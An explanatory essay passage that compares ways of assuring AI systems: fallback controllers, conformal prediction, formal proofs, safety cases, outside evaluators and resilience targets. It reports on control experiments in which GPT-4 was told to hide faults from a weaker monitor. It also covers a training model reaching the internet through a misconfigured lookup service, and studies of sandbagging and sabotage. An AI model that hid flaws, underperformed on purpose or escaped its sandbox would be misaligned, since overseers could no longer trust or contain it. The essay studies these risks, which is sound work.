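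This calculation holds whatever the complex controller does, even if it fails in a way nobody has imagined. The engineers need to know about the brakes, the road and the sensors instead. On ice, where the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second each second, it would need over 100 metres to stop, and a switch set for dry roads would act much too late. If the sensors missed the obstacle, the switch wouldn't act at all.

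General-purpose agents rarely have an equivalent of braking. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system may leave them worse off than if it had finished. The switch would also have to detect when the agent was close to doing harm, and there is no formula for how close an email is to causing harm, as there is for braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*). A program that could estimate this might be as hard to verify as the agent.

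Simple checks on a system's inputs and outputs are easier to add. In *Predictable Software*, Candea suggests "fuses" that reject unexpected inputs and "guards" that stop a program when its output breaks a known rule. A guard can be much simpler than the program it checks. For example, it is hard to find the prime factors of a large number, but easy to check them by multiplying them together. Candea would let a program fail as long as it does so in one of a few known ways that people have prepared for. But somebody has to be able to state the rule, so a guard can check that an agent never pays more than $500 but not that it never gives bad advice.

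Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested a looser version of this idea in 2023. They instructed GPT-4 to hide faults in some of the code it wrote. They then used GPT-3.5, a weaker model they assumed was too limited to plot against them, to pick out suspicious code for people to review. This caught many more of the hidden faults than simpler methods did. But nobody had verified GPT-3.5 the way engineers verify the simple controller in Simplex, so the evidence that it was reliable came from its performance against the attacks the researchers tried.

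### Knowing when not to answer

A system can also be more trustworthy if it declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, is a way to do this with a guarantee. Suppose a program assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis of a skin condition, and doctors know the right diagnosis for 999 patients whose data the developers didn't use in training. The hospital will accept missing the right diagnosis 10 per cent of the time.

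1. For each of the 999 patients, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the program gave to the right diagnosis. High scores mean the program did badly.
2. Put the scores in order and find the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis with a score of 0.8 or less, which means every diagnosis that the program considers at least 20 per cent likely.

If the new patient resembles the other 999, the list will include the right diagnosis at least 90 per cent of the time. Her score for the right diagnosis is equally likely to take any position in the order of all 1,000 scores. The right diagnosis is on her list if its score is among the lowest 900, which has a chance of 900/1,000. (Ties can only raise the chance.) In general, with *n* patients and an allowance of α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

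This proof does not depend on how the program works. It holds even for a very bad program, though most of the lists would then be long. The hospital can let the program answer for patients whose list has a single entry and send everyone else to a specialist.

The 90 per cent is an average, and it may not apply to the patients who matter most. With any one set of 999 patients, the true figure will usually be between 88 and 92 per cent. If one patient in ten has dark skin and the program misses the right diagnosis for all of them, it can still meet the guarantee by being right about everyone else. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the patients whom the program doesn't refer. Suppose 600 patients in 1,000 get a single diagnosis, and all 100 misses are among them. The program would then be right about only 500 of those 600, or 83 per cent.

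The guarantee fails altogether if new patients differ from the old ones. Suppose 90 per cent of the original patients were easy cases, whose lists included the right diagnosis 95 per cent of the time, and the other 10 per cent were hard cases, with a figure of 45 per cent:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%

If a second hospital uses the same threshold and half of its patients are hard cases, its figure will be

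0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%

The misses have tripled, though the program hasn't changed. The second hospital wouldn't discover this from the lists alone, because nothing in a list shows whether the right answer is missing.

There are partial remedies. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to reweight the old cases if people know how much more or less common each type of case has become. In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès showed how to adjust the threshold as results come in, making the lists longer after a miss and slightly shorter after a success. This brings the long-run rate of misses back to the chosen level, even if conditions change unexpectedly. But it works only if someone finds out the right answers fairly soon, and the adjustment comes too late for the first patients affected by a change.

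Language models create a further problem because they have no short list of possible answers. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed breaking an answer into separate claims and removing the least certain ones, with the cut-off set so that everything left is correct in, say, 90 per cent of answers. As with the diagnoses, the guarantee holds only for questions like those used to set the cut-off, and people trying to make a model fail will choose different ones.

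### Proof about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a much stronger guarantee. It requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes in that model are unacceptable, and a verifier that either proves the AI system will avoid those outcomes or gives an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

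For example, an AI system might plan when to open the gates of a dam. The world model would describe how rain and the gates affect the water level, and the specification would forbid the water from rising above the wall. The verifier would try to prove that a particular plan keeps the chance of an overflow below one in a million a year. It wouldn't have to analyse the neural network that wrote the plan, which avoids much of the difficulty of verifying large networks. The operators would reject any plan that the verifier couldn't prove safe.

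The proof is only about the model, so it leaves out the chance that the model itself is wrong:

P(overflow) ≤ P(overflow, according to the model) + P(the model is wrong in a way that matters)

If engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that their model of a dam leaves out something important, such as a landslide into the reservoir, they can't claim that the dam's chance of failure is much below 1 per cent, even if they prove flawlessly from the model that it is one in a million. Rushby's calculation about perfect programs has the same weakness because it depends on an expert's opinion that no proof can replace.

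Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody will soon have good enough models for the dangers that people worry about most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, someone would need to model its effects on the human body, which is very complicated. They would also need precise, current data about the particular person's body.

A world model can be useful without being exact. Engineers can make it deliberately cautious, for example by assuming that the heaviest rain physically possible might fall every day. A proof would then hold for any weather, but the only plan that could be proved safe might be to keep the reservoir almost empty. A similarly cautious model for DNA might rule out every new sequence.

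Researchers have made more progress on writing proofs than on modelling the world. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme along these lines, led by Dalrymple. In 2025 a team that included Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, gave language models more than 12,000 ready-made formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the specifications in one programming language, Dafny, but on only 27 per cent in another, Lean.

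### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case is much like the dependability case that the National Research Council's committee recommended in 2007. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do so.

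A safety case breaks a main claim, such as "agents in training cannot reach the internet", into narrower claims that would together make it true. It supports those claims with evidence, such as firewall settings and records of tests in which agents tried to get out. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail even if all its evidence is accurate. For example, a computer with no direct internet connection may still be allowed to look up website addresses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training at OpenAI used a badly configured address-lookup service to get limited internet access in September 2026, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

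A safety case can fail because nobody thought of an important defeater, meaning a reason the argument might be wrong. Long arguments are also less certain than the individual claims they rely on. If the top claim depends on ten narrower claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on safety cases for decades, considered how developers were using them for AI. They worried that developers drew the system's boundaries too narrowly, for instance by assessing a model without the people and software around it. They also thought developers hadn't said clearly enough which risks are tolerable. Their most serious criticism is that the methods lack theories that would justify conclusions about how a system will behave.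 An engineer can test a few steel bars and draw conclusions about a whole bridge because she has a theory of how steel carries loads, but someone who tests a language model on 1,000 questions has no comparable theory of how it will answer the next one.

They add that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that doing more of what works for everyday software won't provide it. They recommend safety cases anyway, in a stricter form where people search for defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) and approve the case only when they are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

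### What developers require of themselves

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings "emergent complexity".

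Outsiders could check many of the measures in OpenAI's training guidelines. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track whether models notice that they are being tested, and set thresholds at which this awareness halts further work. They should also use the models themselves to look for ways out of the training environment, and keep unalterable records of what agents did. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review the case for a training run and that any of them should be able to veto it. The guidelines cover training a model but not releasing it.

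Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a big improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but not enough to make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, the weakness Wulf would have pointed to. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, people would learn less about what the model is trying to do as the safeguards improved.

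By November OpenAI had introduced the safety cases it had earlier proposed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and holds one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access.

In 2024 Anthropic sketched parts of safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities. Good test results would be weak evidence that such a model was safe, so Anthropic considered other kinds of evidence, such as examining the inside of the model or showing that safeguards would work even if the model tried to defeat them. In October 2025 the company published a pilot report on the risk that its models at the time might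 sabotage its work. It judged the risk of a resulting catastrophe to be very low but not negligible, and METR, which reviewed the report, agreed.

### Who checks

A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in approving it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee those decisions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

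Apollo's assignment resembles a safety case in miniature. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months on four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- Training did not reward such behaviour.
- Tough tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it when employees used them.
- If a model did reason about it, people could detect the reasoning.

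The second and third claims depend heavily on the last, because a clean record is weak evidence if monitors miss most attempts. This problem may grow, since OpenAI has found that models get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement and considers the four organisations credible, but argues that it falls short of that promise.

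Outside checks also depend on insiders being willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

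In December OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring all companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the leaders would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text. They did not specify who would enforce the limits. The figures OpenAI published for its own models come from internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

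### Resilience

Some failures will get past all of these precautions, so a buyer can also ask how a system and its owners cope with failure. The buyer can require them to meet separate targets for detecting, containing, recovering from and reporting failures, none of which depends on predicting the failure.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for a long time. When employees used it, it failed in new ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

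OpenAI has since published some targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern appearing. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A central control stops further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work needs.

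Under those targets, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. A response within an hour would be quick enough for an attack that takes days, as the one on Hugging Face did, but an agent can publish a stolen file in seconds. Whether an hour is acceptable therefore depends on what the agent can access, and a developer could allow slower responses for agents with fewer permissions.

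Engineers can test resilience with drills. If they plant 300 violations and the monitors catch every one, then by the rule of three the monitors probably miss fewer than 1 per cent of such violations. But real violations may be harder to spot. Several layers of protection can also fail together, like the 27 student programs, if what gets past one layer also gets past the others.

Recovery is the part that engineers have measured for longest. The standard formula for the share of time a service is available is

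availability = *F* / (*F* + *R*)

where *F* is the average time until it fails and *R* the average time to repair it. Halving *R* helps exactly as much as doubling *F*, and is often easier, because a repair procedure such as restarting works after many different faults. Candea points out that averages can mislead here. Suppose users give up after 8 seconds. A service that recovers in 6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, will take longer than 8 about one time in five if the times follow a bell curve. One that always takes exactly 8 seconds has a worse average but never loses them.

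Reporting lets other people learn from a failure that only one company has seen. Leveson's example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected voluntary reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976. Its staff send out alerts about urgent hazards and study the other reports for patterns, and their analysis has led to changes in cockpit design that reduce pilots' mistakes. A report can describe a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone, so reporting works even for failures that are new to everybody.

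Resilience does not help when the first failure is unacceptable. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches before he resigned, made this objection in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks that relying on fixing problems once they appear will not work for autonomous agents, and that AI companies should have overlapping safeguards like those of nuclear plants and busy airports. An operator can restart a crashed server but cannot reverse a patient's death. Resilience is a reasonable criterion where failures are small and reversible, but where they aren't, it has to come with limits on what the system can do.

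| Criterion | What people must know beforehand | Evidence that would satisfy it | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints from losses (STPA) | Which losses are unacceptable, and who or what controls each part | An enforced constraint for every unsafe command | A loss nobody named, or a connection missing from the diagram |
| Simple controller in reserve (Simplex) | A safe fallback, and how close the system is to the point of no return | Proof that the fallback works from every state where the switch may act | Faulty sensors, changed physical conditions, or no safe fallback |
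| Calibrated abstention (conformal prediction) | Right answers for a sample of similar cases | A threshold set on cases kept out of training | New kinds of case, attackers, or errors concentrated in one group |
| Proof against a world model | A model of everything relevant, and a formal definition of harm | A machine-checked proof | Something important missing from the model or the definition |
| Safety case | The main claims, and the reasons they might be false | An argument that has survived independent attempts to defeat it | An overlooked defeater, or reviewers who lack access or independence |
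| Resilience | What damage people can reverse, and how fast it could spread | Drills and incident records that meet set times | Irreversible harm, undetected failures, or layers that fail together |
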